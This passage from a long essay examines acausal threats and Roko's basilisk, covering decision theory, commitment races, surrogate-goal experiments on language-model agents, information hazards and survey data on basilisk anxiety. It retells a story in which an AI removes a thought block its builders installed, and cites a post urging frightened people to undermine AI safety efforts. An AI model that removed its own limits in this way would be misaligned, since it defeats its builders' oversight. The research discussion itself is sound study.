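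*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more extreme example. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions, left a note saying she put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. An FDT agent takes the left box and dies, because people disposed to take it would almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should tell you to choose the best outcome when you know for certain what each choice will bring.

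Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, replied that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across all the situations that could have arisen. The person who burns is in one of the very rare situations where the predictor was wrong. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) adds that a predictor who acts on what you would do in some situation is in effect playing a game with you. An agent with a good strategy for that game can still look irrational in the unlikely case that the prediction fails.

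The argument continued in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects that FDT can leave people worse off, such as when a government tortures everyone who believes in it. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that critics who invent such cases would never hold other ways of making decisions to the same standard. The reply is reasonable, since a government could torture believers in CDT too, but it doesn't settle whether you should pay Schwarz's $1.

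Whether an agent attracts threats doesn't depend much on who is right. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent vengeful enough to ruin the blackmailer rather than submit will rarely face blackmail either. MacAskill suggests that paying can be the right act even though one should be the sort of person who wouldn't pay. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) treats FDT as a theory of what to commit to in advance, leaving open whether keeping the commitment is rational. In all these views, agents who predictably refuse get fewer threats, and a blackmailer doesn't need to care why.

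The dispute does matter to an agent who hasn't yet decided to refuse, if a threatener may already have made its prediction. In the retro blackmail case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the AI can reprogram itself to refuse, but only after the researcher has obtained its original code. A CDT agent reasons that it can't change the code the researcher is reading. If that code makes the researcher expect payment, the virus will come anyway, and refusing will cost the AI $150 million instead of $100 million. It might therefore pay up to $49 million to avoid being reprogrammed. An FDT agent reprograms itself because it expects the researcher to have predicted this decision.

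A person who follows CDT and learns about a distant threatener is in a similar position. She can't see how resolving to refuse would change a prediction the threatener has already made. But she also has no causal reason to give in unless she thinks she may be a simulation.

### Threateners that refusal does not deter

Refusing protects an agent only if the threatener's decision depends on how that agent would respond. MacAskill notes that a predictor may not model a person's reasoning. The predictor might just know that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tend to take two. Suppose the mechanical blackmailer likewise sends the letter to everyone in a town where nearly everybody pays. A resident who refuses still gets the letter and loses $1,000,000. An FDT agent living there would recognise that her decision doesn't affect whether the letter comes, so she would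 pay.

Refusal faces a serious difficulty as a defence against distant threateners, who have only a statistical picture of people on Earth. If most people would give in, one person's resolve to refuse may not discourage such a threatener. It helps if many others reason as she does, because the threatener can then predict her refusal as part of a pattern.

Other threateners may not predict anything. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 blackmailers predict perfectly and the other one runs her program against everybody. A refuser loses $1,000,000 to that one, an average of $1,000 per blackmailer, which is the same as a payer loses. A refuser could make an exception for blackmailers who would have threatened her whatever she did, but paying them would give other blackmailers a reason to become like them, perhaps by handing the decision to a machine that ignores predictions.

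She can answer this by giving in only to blackmailers who were already undeterrable, and refusing those who became so to profit from her exception. This policy removes the incentive to become undeterrable, but she has to know how the blackmailer came to be that way. If she guesses wrong, she may reward someone who used the tactic, or refuse someone who didn't and suffer the harm without discouraging anyone. The two sides may also end up in a commitment race, in which each gains by binding itself before the other does.

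### Threats and hard bargains

To refuse every threat, an agent must be able to recognise threats. Suppose a union says its members will strike unless their employer raises their pay. The strike would hurt the employer and cost the workers their wages, so the union's statement fits the definition of a threat used here. But an employer who refused on principle to respond to any strike would probably do worse than one who negotiated.

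A useful test is whether the other side would lose anything by carrying out the harm, but this can be hard to apply. Suppose a company offers to buy a small shop and says that it will otherwise open a branch next door. If the branch would make money anyway, the company is giving the owner accurate information, and she may do well to sell. If the branch would lose money and the company wants only to frighten her, a policy of refusing might have prevented the threat. She would need to see the company's accounts to know which is true. A company that knew about her policy would also have a reason to arrange its affairs so that the branch would make money.

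Acausal bargaining makes it harder to tell a trade from a threat because the parties have no shared history to compare a proposal with. Suppose a distant agent will help the things you value if you help the things it values, and won't otherwise. That is a trade if the agent would normally leave those things alone. If it would normally have helped them and withholds the help only to influence you, the proposal looks more like a threat. You can't observe what the agent would normally have done. Yudkowsky's advice to accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at blackmail depends on this distinction, and an agent that mistakes one for the other will either reject good trades or reward threats.

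### People who are not sure they would refuse

Many people would like to be someone who refuses but suspect they would give in if they were frightened enough. A good predictor responds to what they would really do, so announcing a principle isn't enough. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* compares committing to refuse with telling yourself at night that you will get up early, which can work even if you don't feel like it in the morning. It accepts that whether anyone could keep such a commitment when their life was at stake is an empirical question.

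A person can sometimes deter a threat without being certain to refuse it. The mechanical blackmailer gains $1,000 if her victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if he refuses. By the earlier threshold for selective threats, c/(g + c), she should run the program only if the chance of payment is above about 99.9%. She should therefore expect to lose money on a victim with a 1% chance of refusing, even though he will almost certainly pay if the letter comes.

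This protection depends on the blackmailer losing a lot when her victim refuses. If she lost only $1 instead of $1,000,000, she would gain on average by threatening anyone with more than about a one in a thousand chance of paying. A refusal might be a similarly small loss to a threatener with vast resources, just as the number of aware people mattered less in the earlier model when punishment took few resources. To be protected, a person would then have to be almost certain to refuse, and few people can honestly say they would refuse when threatened with torture.

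### Surrogate goals

An agent that can't rely on refusing could try to make threats less harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues tested one way to do this, called a surrogate goal, on AI agents built from language models. In the earlier example, a trader, here called Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about her rival, Bob. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

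A surrogate goal reduces the harm when someone carries out a threat. It needn't make threats rarer, because the agent can stay as willing to give in as before. Alice, the threatener, has no reason to oppose it, since her chances of success stay the same, whereas she would get nothing if the agent never gave in. Bob also doesn't have to judge how strong her bargaining position is. But Alice has to believe that his agent really cares about burned money, and even then she has no reason to prefer burning money to running the ads. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats about the ads. But if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal, this change might lead his agent to respond in ways he didn't want.

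The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether the agents responded to both in the same way. The researchers tried explaining surrogate goals in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on examples, and splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money and, if so, rewrites that threat as the ordinary one. It then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context, without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals. In a variant, the researchers also fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

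Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the prompt alone. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Side effects matter because an agent that cared about burned money in every situation might neglect its real work to prevent money from being burned. The scenarios specified which threat the agent faced, so the experiment didn't test whether a threatener free to choose would switch to burning money.

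An acausal threatener that could read such an agent's code might see the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. A human would find this method much harder to use, because someone afraid of torture can't simply decide to be equally afraid of a stranger burning $100, and a threatener that predicted her well would know she wasn't.

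## Whether ignorance can be chosen as a defence

A person who suspects she would give in to an acausal threat, and who can't change what she fears, might prefer not to learn about such threats at all. But by the time she considers this, she usually knows there is something to avoid. Choosing not to learn more may not protect her as well as never having heard of the subject would.

### Not knowing and not looking

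Mia has never heard of Roko's basilisk. Nora saw a headline about an idea that is dangerous to understand and closed the page without reading on. Neither could say what the AI wants, but Mia has no attitude to the threat at all, whereas Nora is vaguely aware of it and has a policy of not looking into it.

Nora's policy might fail, because a threatener that can predict how people respond to threats could also predict that some of them will choose to stay ignorant, and punish them for that choice. If so, ignorance would protect only people like Mia, who never chose it.

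Being predictable doesn't in itself hurt Nora. In the Copenhagen bargaining experiment, players benefited from refusing to look only when the other player knew about it. A threatener that foresees Nora's policy knows she will never learn its demand, so it has the same reason to leave her alone as a racketeer has to skip a customer he can't find. She also meets Schelling's condition that the defence must come before the threat, provided the threatener predicts her policy before choosing its own.

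The answer therefore depends on whether a threatener would gain by punishing people who choose not to look. Like the fines for breaking unread fire regulations, this punishment deters only people who expect it.

Nora hasn't heard of anyone being punished for closing a web page. Punishing her for it would amount to a second acausal threat, with the demand that she keep reading. To take that threat seriously, she would need to know something about who was making it and whether they would carry it out, and she stopped reading before she learned any of this.

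The earlier model, with its gain of 10, cost of 1 and susceptibility of 0.5, gives a rough idea of when the punishment would pay. Let q be the share of people like Nora who would read on because of the punishment. The threatener's average gain from each of them is

0.5q × 10 − (1 − 0.5q) × 1 = 5.5q − 1

This is positive only if q is above 2/11, or about 18%. If the threatener lost only 0.001 by punishing someone, it would be enough for one person in 5,000 to read on. A threatener with vast resources might therefore gain something by frightening people like Nora. But it would gain more by bluffing, since people who have avoided the subject are even less able than others to tell whether a punishment is real.

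Nora may also find her policy hard to keep. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni suspects that people overestimate the acausal power of their intentions, because someone who merely intends to do something can still decide otherwise. If Nora is going to reopen the page next week out of curiosity, a good predictor will expect that. Even if she never reopens it, she might work out the argument herself.

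### Commitment races

When agents can predict each other and make binding commitments, choosing to remain ignorant can keep threats away and also get the agents a larger share of whatever they are bargaining over.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and will usually give in to credible threats itself, so Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards. Because such an agent adjusts to the commitments it knows about, it does better to make its own before it learns about anyone else's.

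For example, suppose two agents have to divide $10. If their demands add up to more than $10, neither gets anything. Each can bind itself to demand $9 without looking at what the other has done, or it can look first and then make the best of what it finds. If both look first, suppose they agree on $5 each:

| | Other agent looks first | Other agent commits blindly |
|---|---|---|
| **You look first** | $5 each | You get $1, the other gets $9 |
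| **You commit blindly** | You get $9, the other gets $1 | Nothing for either |

An agent that commits blindly wins $9 from one that looks, because the second agent can then do no better than take the remaining $1. The two agents are therefore playing a game of chicken over whether to look. Committing blindly pays better on average as long as the other agent is less than 80% likely to do the same. If both commit blindly 80% of the time, neither can gain by changing its own strategy, but they get nothing in 64% of cases and average only $1.80 each.

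An agent can commit first in Kokotajlo's sense even if it commits later in time, because that sense depends on the order in which each agent learns about the other and makes its choices. Imagine an AI that has existed for a thousand years and is studying what younger civilisations will build. It works out that one of their AIs will have bound itself to demand $9. If the older AI hasn't yet committed to anything, it settles for $1. The younger AI went first because it committed before it had thought about the older one.

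Two early commitments can ruin both sides even if neither wanted to bully anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. Both solutions are respectable accounts of a fair deal, but they can differ.

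Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of energy. The first can use all of it, but the second can use only 50 units. The Nash solution maximises the product of what the two sides gain, which gives them 50 units each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so the first AI gets about 67 units and the second about 33, which is two-thirds of the maximum for each. If the first AI has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, each sees the other as a bully. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into a war that both would rather avoid.

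Both AIs would have done better to learn more before committing, but each had a reason to commit while it knew very little. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that people can't really bind themselves this way. An AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to bind itself.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't find out about it. If Carl throws his steering wheel out of the window, Anna can wear a blindfold so that she doesn't see him do it. Kokotajlo replied that Carl can still see Anna. By refusing to look, she has in effect committed herself to acting on what she already believes, and she hopes that he will adjust.

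### An answer that doesn't require ignorance

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. Suppose you think an even split of $10 is fair, and the other player insists on $6. Yudkowsky's policy would be to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than $5, so the extra demand gains nothing. For a demand of $9, the probability would be slightly below 5/9. Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, and you have no reason to avoid learning about the commitment.

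You both lose money whenever you refuse, but this shouldn't happen often if the other player responds to incentives. But the other player can use the same method on you. It can find out what you consider fair and punish you according to how far this is from its own view. If it thinks that it deserves $6 and you think that it deserves $5, each of you may punish the other. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid this. Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless decision theory, sees no good reason to expect most of them to agree on what is fair.

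Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is also doubtful. Yudkowsky has said what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that answer into a general decision theory, even informally. If nobody can, agents that would be harmed by what they learn still have a reason to consider staying ignorant.

### Postponing thought about hostile agents

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such situations well, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people build will be like that. In the discussion under his post, he suggested a cautious form of ignorance. An AI would keep thinking about most things, including cooperation and commitment races in general, but it would put off thinking in detail about hostile agents' possible commitments until it had found and adopted good bargaining strategies.

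This would be like Nora learning how to deal with threats in general before reading about any particular one. It is more attractive than permanent ignorance because the AI gives up only a little knowledge, and only temporarily. It also avoids the crude commitments an AI might make if it stopped thinking altogether.

To use ignorance as a defence, an AI would need to recognise dangerous lines of thought before following them very far. Even basic game theory gives some information about what other agents are likely to do. For example, an AI that works out why committing early is an advantage has already learned something about the commitments it may face.

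Kokotajlo also suggested that an AI could have a firm rule against letting others exploit it. Such a rule deters exploiters who respond to incentives. But DiGiovanni replied that an exploiter may reason that it would lose bargaining power by compromising, and so adopt an equally firm rule against being fair. Kokotajlo accepted that such an exploiter could still do a lot of harm, even though it would gain nothing from a victim who refused. Postponing thought doesn't solve this problem either, because the exploiter will carry out its policy whether or not the AI has learned about it.

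DiGiovanni would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs and have people focus on making any conflicts less harmful, for example by using surrogate goals. Kokotajlo agreed and pointed out that AIs could postpone the choice too.

Wei Dai questioned whether the AIs would handle threats better than people do. People change their lives because of threats of hell, and governments negotiate with terrorists. If AIs learn about bargaining from humans, or defer to them, they may be just as easy to exploit. Dai also thinks exploitation by a superintelligence could be much worse than by other people, since it could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

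Kokotajlo replied that human societies mostly work in spite of these weaknesses. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. This is more reassuring about AIs that live in the same society than about threats from other universes, where there may be nobody to enforce any rules.

### What updateless agents can safely learn

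An updateless agent might seem to have no use for ignorance. In one bet on a coin toss, someone asks you for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. Once the coin has landed heads, agents following CDT or EDT see no benefit in paying, so they refuse.

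The person could use the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin and ask you for the money if the digit is even. If you would refuse to pay once you knew it was even, you have a reason not to work it out before committing to pay. An updateless agent can work out the digit and still pay, because it follows the policy that looked best before it knew.

In reply to Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent punishes it for learning, even at a loss to itself. From an updateless standpoint, learning just means responding to new information as the agent's past self would have wanted.

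Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn new things, but thinks it still faces a hard choice about which of them should affect what it does. In the game of chicken, you can avoid a crash by letting your action depend on what the other driver does, but this also lets the other driver make you swerve by driving straight. Whether you should allow this depends on what you believe about other drivers, and you have to decide before learning more about them. Two updateless drivers who each think the other is probably timid may both resolve to drive straight whatever they see, and then crash even though both see it coming.

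Greater intelligence may not help. Soto contrasts beating a human at Go, which gets easier as you get smarter, with beating a copy of yourself, which doesn't, because the copy improves too. Similarly, more intelligent agents may find better ways both to coordinate and to cheat.

One commenter suggested that agents should be updateless about what they observe but not about what they calculate. Thinking clearly would then never count against them, though they would have to accept losing money on bets such as the one about pi. Soto replied that other agents might still gain by exploiting anyone who followed this rule. The rule also offers little protection against acausal threats, since the target learns about the threat by thinking.

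### A possibility that had never occurred to you

Soto's drivers know what could happen but disagree about how likely it is. Sometimes an agent commits itself before thinking of an important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, shows how a predictor can exploit this in a version of chicken where the predictor moves first and the agent, Alice, sees his move.

Alice gets 0 if she drives straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to drive straight whatever he does. An ordinary predictor foresees this and swerves, so she gets 0. But Alice has never considered that the other driver might be reckless and drive straight whatever she plans to do. If she sees him coming straight at her, that possibility will occur to her. If she then thinks he had more than a one-in-ten chance of being reckless from the start, she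 will wish she had planned to swerve.

The ordinary predictor can foresee this as well. If Alice would change her plan after thinking of reckless drivers, he drives straight on purpose to give her the idea, and she swerves. These are her payoffs, with averages for the case where one driver in five is reckless:

| | Ordinary predictor | Reckless driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice sticks to her plan** | 0 | −10 | −2 |
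| **Alice changes her plan** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The ordinary predictor harms Alice by making her aware of something, much as an acausal threat is said to harm people. She could protect herself by refusing to let new ideas change her plans, but then she would crash into every reckless driver. Macé and colleagues think staying open to new ideas is usually better, even though others can sometimes exploit this.

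A distant threatener is in a weaker position than Alice's predictor, because it can't bring an idea to her attention. She would have to think of the threat herself or hear about it from someone else.

### Whether there is any need to hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) argues that agents can take their time before committing, provided they commit before they simulate each other. The only other deadline is the point at which an agent has used so much computing power to decide that nobody else could work out what it decided.

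In the post's main example, two agents each commit to a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment, and to a limited punishment if their demands overlap. Suppose each demands 51%. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. A small misjudgement therefore loses them a little of the pie without starting a war.

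Larger misjudgements lead to much larger losses. In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. If they had also adopted the punishment rule from the pie example, each would get 20%, or nothing if both had demanded two-thirds.

The post's author soon found problems with the argument. An agent might accidentally imagine the other too accurately while still deciding what to commit to, so avoiding a deliberate simulation may not be enough. This is close to what frightens people about acausal threats. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working.

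Three days later, the author described a flaw that might be fatal. An agent could decide to give in to anyone who committed before they could have known it would give in. This seems to have no downside, since people can't respond to an exception they don't know about. But it lets agents who commit early and in ignorance win after all, which brings back the pressure to commit quickly. The author still thought that limited punishments might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

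Agents that can communicate may not need to be ignorant. *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* suggests a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each agent can confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others decide. This requires a shared system for making commitments, which agents in separate universes don't have.

### Building an AI that doesn't think about them

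The builders of an AI could also choose ignorance on its behalf. Yudkowsky has suggested first building advanced AIs for limited tasks and stopping them from thinking about distant superintelligences. *Epistemic exclusion*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI and mathematics, describes this kind of limit, in which the AI doesn't model some part of reality, or models it only crudely, and ideally has no preference for changing this.

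An exclusion wouldn't raise the puzzle about Nora, because the AI itself wouldn't have decided to avoid anything. If the exclusion worked perfectly, the AI would be as ignorant as Mia. The builders would know what they had kept from it, so a threatener could still try to influence them, but the builders would have only a vague idea of the threatener.

It is hard to keep an AI ignorant of one fact, because most facts are connected to many others. Arbital's example is an AI that is supposed to predict everything else in the world very well without knowing what is in your basement. Your electricity bill and the things you carry downstairs are clues. If the builders forbade it to model the basement, the AI would probably create something that did the same job under another description, because this would improve its other predictions.

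Mathematics has the same problem. An AI that mustn't know whether 333 is prime would have to avoid adding up the digits of 333, because any number whose digits add up to 9 is divisible by 9. It would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111.

A capable AI might need to think about many topics related to distant superintelligences, such as how often life evolves, how AIs bargain and whether it is itself in a simulation. If it also considered how it would try to influence another AI, it would already have the beginnings of a model of a threatener.

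Arbital notes that a partial exclusion might be enough in practice. If Yudkowsky is right that only a detailed model makes someone worth threatening, the AI can be aware of distant superintelligences as long as it doesn't model them in detail. This seems much more achievable than complete ignorance, though the article says nobody had yet investigated the approach.

A LessWrong user argued that an exclusion probably wouldn't last, and illustrated this with a story. In the story, an AI reads *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's novella about hackers investigating a mysterious figure whose slow replies suggest he may be outside Earth. The AI starts to wonder who its own makers really are. When it tries to think about distant superintelligences, it notices that something is blocking its thoughts.

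The AI's human makers may have installed the block to protect it, but the AI can't rule out that an alien superintelligence has already interfered with it and installed the block to avoid discovery. Because the AI cares about the real humans, it feels obliged to find out, so it removes the block. Its makers could have reassured it by explaining what the block was for, but that would have introduced the subject they wanted it to avoid.

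The user concluded that it would be more practical to give the AI a sound "logical immune system", an ability to consider such threats without being influenced by them. The AI would have no reason to undo this, but the user admitted to having no idea how to build it. The story gives a good reason to think that resistance would last longer than ignorance, but doesn't show that it would be easier to create. It also assumes that the AI is able and willing to remove its own limits, which a successful exclusion would prevent.

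### What ignorance costs

An agent that refuses to think about distant agents can't cooperate with them either. Nora probably loses very little by refusing, since she doesn't know enough about distant agents to trade with them. But a superintelligence might lose a great deal if acausal trade is possible.

Ignorance also makes it harder to prepare. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Builders who have never thought about threats could mistakenly prevent an AI from adopting one. For example, they might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone, nobody could give approval, and the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal when it most needed one. The Center would make an exception for this case, but builders who had avoided the subject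 wouldn't know that they needed it.

Nora also can't easily check whether staying ignorant was wise. She would have to compare what she might lose to threats with what she might gain by understanding them, and both depend on facts she has decided not to learn. If nothing bad happens, she can't tell whether her ignorance protected her or there was never any danger. Her best option may be to ask someone she trusts who has already read the argument whether she needs to worry about it.

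## The harm the idea itself does, and whether to keep it quiet

If Nora asks someone she trusts whether acausal threats are worth worrying about, that person has to decide how much to tell her. A proper answer would explain the idea she has been avoiding, but refusing to answer might frighten her. LessWrong faced the same choice with all its readers in 2010 and suppressed discussion of the idea, which then became famous.

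### What kind of hazard it is

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. Four of the categories in his catalogue could apply to acausal threats:

| Hazard | The risk | How it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment hazard** | Learning something weakens your ability to commit yourself credibly | You can no longer ignore a threat simply by not having heard of it |
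| **Knowing-too-much hazard** | Knowing something makes you a target, or makes people dislike you | The AI singles out people who knew about it |
| **Attention hazard** | Drawing attention to an idea increases the danger, even if the idea is already public | An AI or a person decides that acausal threats are worth trying |
| **Psychological reaction hazard** | Learning something makes you sad, disappointed or otherwise unhappy | You lie awake worrying |

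Roko's claim that the AI would punish people who knew about existential risks describes a knowing-too-much hazard. Bostrom's main example of this hazard is the death of Stalin's wife in 1932, apparently by suicide. Officials blamed appendicitis, which put the people who knew the real cause in grave danger. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate later received death sentences in a supposedly unrelated trial. Roko's case is odd because his AI wants people to know about it, whereas Stalin's government would have preferred that nobody knew. The AI gains only from people who know about it, and it punishes them for failing to act on what they know.

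Bostrom also distinguishes idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous by itself, from data hazards, where specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Roko treated the basilisk as an idea hazard. If Yudkowsky is right that only a detailed model makes someone worth threatening, the danger would come from data about a particular superintelligence, and nobody has that data.

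If acausal threats don't work on people, hearing about them doesn't give a threatener power over anyone, and the top two rows of the table don't apply. An attention hazard could remain, because a person or an AI might still try such a threat by mistake or as a bluff. The fear also remains, because people can fear things that don't exist.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes harm from false information, so "an AI will torture you for reading this" isn't one if it is false. But it is true that Roko made the argument, and true information can hurt someone who combines it with a false belief. Bostrom calls this an ideological hazard. In his example, Bob believes he must obey a certain scripture. It includes an instruction to drink sea water, but Bob hasn't read that part, and accurately telling him about it could make him ill. Similarly, an accurate summary of Roko's post could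 harm a reader who wrongly believes that a superintelligence would carry out any threat that might have helped it.

For some hazards of this kind, Bostrom suggests giving people more information. You could hide the scripture's page about sea water from Bob, but its other pages would still put him in danger. He would be safer if he learned that the scripture can be wrong.

An explanation wouldn't help against a basilisk like Langford's, which destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. The nearest real example in Bostrom's paper is a 1997 episode of a Japanese cartoon whose flashing explosion sent 685 children to hospital. Flashing lights can cause a seizure whatever the viewer believes about them. Roko's basilisk frightens people only through what they believe, so a good argument might help.

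### How many people it frightens

In 2010 Roko mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who was worried enough to have terrible nightmares. *Don't Read This Post* (Singler, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's notice closing the discussion, which said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". By 2014 *Slate* had reported that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Critics of AI doomsaying still repeat that passage, as in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*. Yudkowsky may have known of more cases than Roko did, but he didn't give a number.

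Later accounts disagree about how much distress the idea caused. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* says some people have suffered serious distress even when they were fairly sure the problem was silly. Wikipedia's article of the same name says people later dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential. The writer Gwern, whom LessWrong's editors quote, thought only a few users took the idea very seriously, and found it funny that outsiders who had never met such a person were so confident about who was affected.

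A survey of LessWrong's wider readership in 2016 provides some actual numbers. It asked people for the longest time they had ever spent worrying about the basilisk, and 1,518 answered:

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| An hour or less | 711 | 46.8% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% |

The questions left room for interpretation. Asked if they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 79% said no, and many of the rest must have counted a passing thought as anxiety. Only 29 of about 1,600 people said they were worried at the time, and another 60 said they worried about everything. Of the 75 people (about 5%) who thought Roko's argument was correct, eight had also said they didn't know what it was, and surveys usually find a few per cent who will agree with almost anything.

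People with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, were much more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk. The survey can't show how common this anxiety is among people who come across the idea in a newspaper, and it leaves out anyone who was so upset that they stopped reading LessWrong. Still, it suggests that a typical reader worries briefly if at all, though a very small number worry for months, and four people said they had worried for years.

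It is harder to tell whether fear changes what people do. People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have given money to Yudkowsky's institute. But they gave only about $6,600, roughly 5% of the total, which is what one would expect from a group of that size. The survey's organiser suspected that people who worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general and donate for that reason.

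More recent evidence is anecdotal. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month a new user turns up who is afraid of the basilisk or something similar. That would count only those who post about it. Critch has heard from a few people that thinking about acausal trade had damaged the mental health of people they knew. These reports are second-hand, and don't show whether the idea caused the anxiety or became a focus for anxiety people already had.

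The basilisk returned to the news in 2025 because of the Zizians, a group whose members face allegations of violence. Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), which introduces a report by Evan Ratliff for *Wired*, mentions the basilisk alongside timeless decision theory and "vegan anarchotranshumanism". This passing mention doesn't show that anyone in the group feared the basilisk, or that the idea had anything to do with the alleged violence.

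The fear could also harm people who don't share it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* concludes that someone who has already thought deeply about the threat should try to speed up AI progress. It adds that they might resign from an AI safety job or undermine efforts to warn others about the dangers of AI. If many people took this advice out of fear of an imaginary threat, they could make a real danger worse.

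### Why reassurance often fails

Raemon describes a pattern among the frightened users. Someone posts their worries, other users explain why acausal extortion doesn't work, and the person asks about a special case the explanation didn't cover. When someone explains that case too, the person asks about another. Raemon thinks many of these people are in an anxiety loop, in which thinking about the threat keeps the anxiety going. One of them agreed in a comment on the post that this was exactly what had happened.

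Raemon therefore recommends finding something else to think about, along with sleep, exercise and time with friends. Someone who can't stop thinking about the subject could ask a friend to take it seriously for one or two conversations of limited length. A therapist can also help and, as one commenter pointed out, doesn't have to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it. Raemon would bet on at least a 30% chance that someone whose worry lasts more than a month has depression or anxiety that needs medical treatment. Raemon calls these suggestions first guesses, having never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried, but knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't troubled by it.

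Another commenter objected that this is advice about feelings and doesn't answer the question. Raemon accepted that there was a difficulty. The claim that AI might kill everyone probably sounds just as strange to most people when they first hear it, and Raemon thinks they should take that claim seriously. It is hard to know whether you yourself are thinking about a danger or are stuck on it.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post by a frightened user, also complains that LessWrong agrees the threat doesn't work but can't agree on why. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since one sound argument would be enough. If three independent arguments each had an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that all three failed would be only 0.8%. The arguments against the basilisk aren't fully independent, though. The arguments that punishment wastes resources and that an AI would do better to bluff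 both assume that punishing people uses resources the AI would rather keep, so they could fail together.

### The comparison with religion

Fear that survives good arguments is familiar from religion. Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager. If you believe in God and God doesn't exist, you have lost little, but if you don't believe and God does exist, you go to hell. Similarly, someone might decide to help build the AI because that would be a small sacrifice compared with being tortured.

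Singler, an anthropologist, points out another resemblance to religion: Roko's AI could punish people after they die, by using their data to make perfect simulations of them. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* she treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, roughly, religious patterns of thought in a setting people regard as secular. This interests her because LessWrong's users tended to define their rationality by contrast with religion.

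Singler deliberately doesn't discuss whether the argument is sound, and an argument isn't wrong just because it resembles a religious one. The frightened user rejects the comparison with Pascal, arguing that people have real reasons to expect a superintelligence on this planet within decades. That is a fair distinction, but those reasons only make the AI's existence more likely and don't give it a reason to punish anyone.

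The question about ignorance also arises in religion. Many Christians believe that God doesn't condemn people who, through no fault of their own, have never heard of him. If so, a missionary who preaches to them may expose them to a punishment they would otherwise have escaped. The missionary can answer that the message also offers them something good. Yudkowsky objected that ideas like the one in Roko's post "presented no potential benefit to anyone", so it was wrong to spread them whether or not they were true.

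Believers who fear hell can also talk to a priest, and churches have had centuries to work out what to tell them. People who feared the basilisk in 2010 had nobody to ask on the site where it appeared, because Yudkowsky had banned the subject.

### How the ban spread the idea

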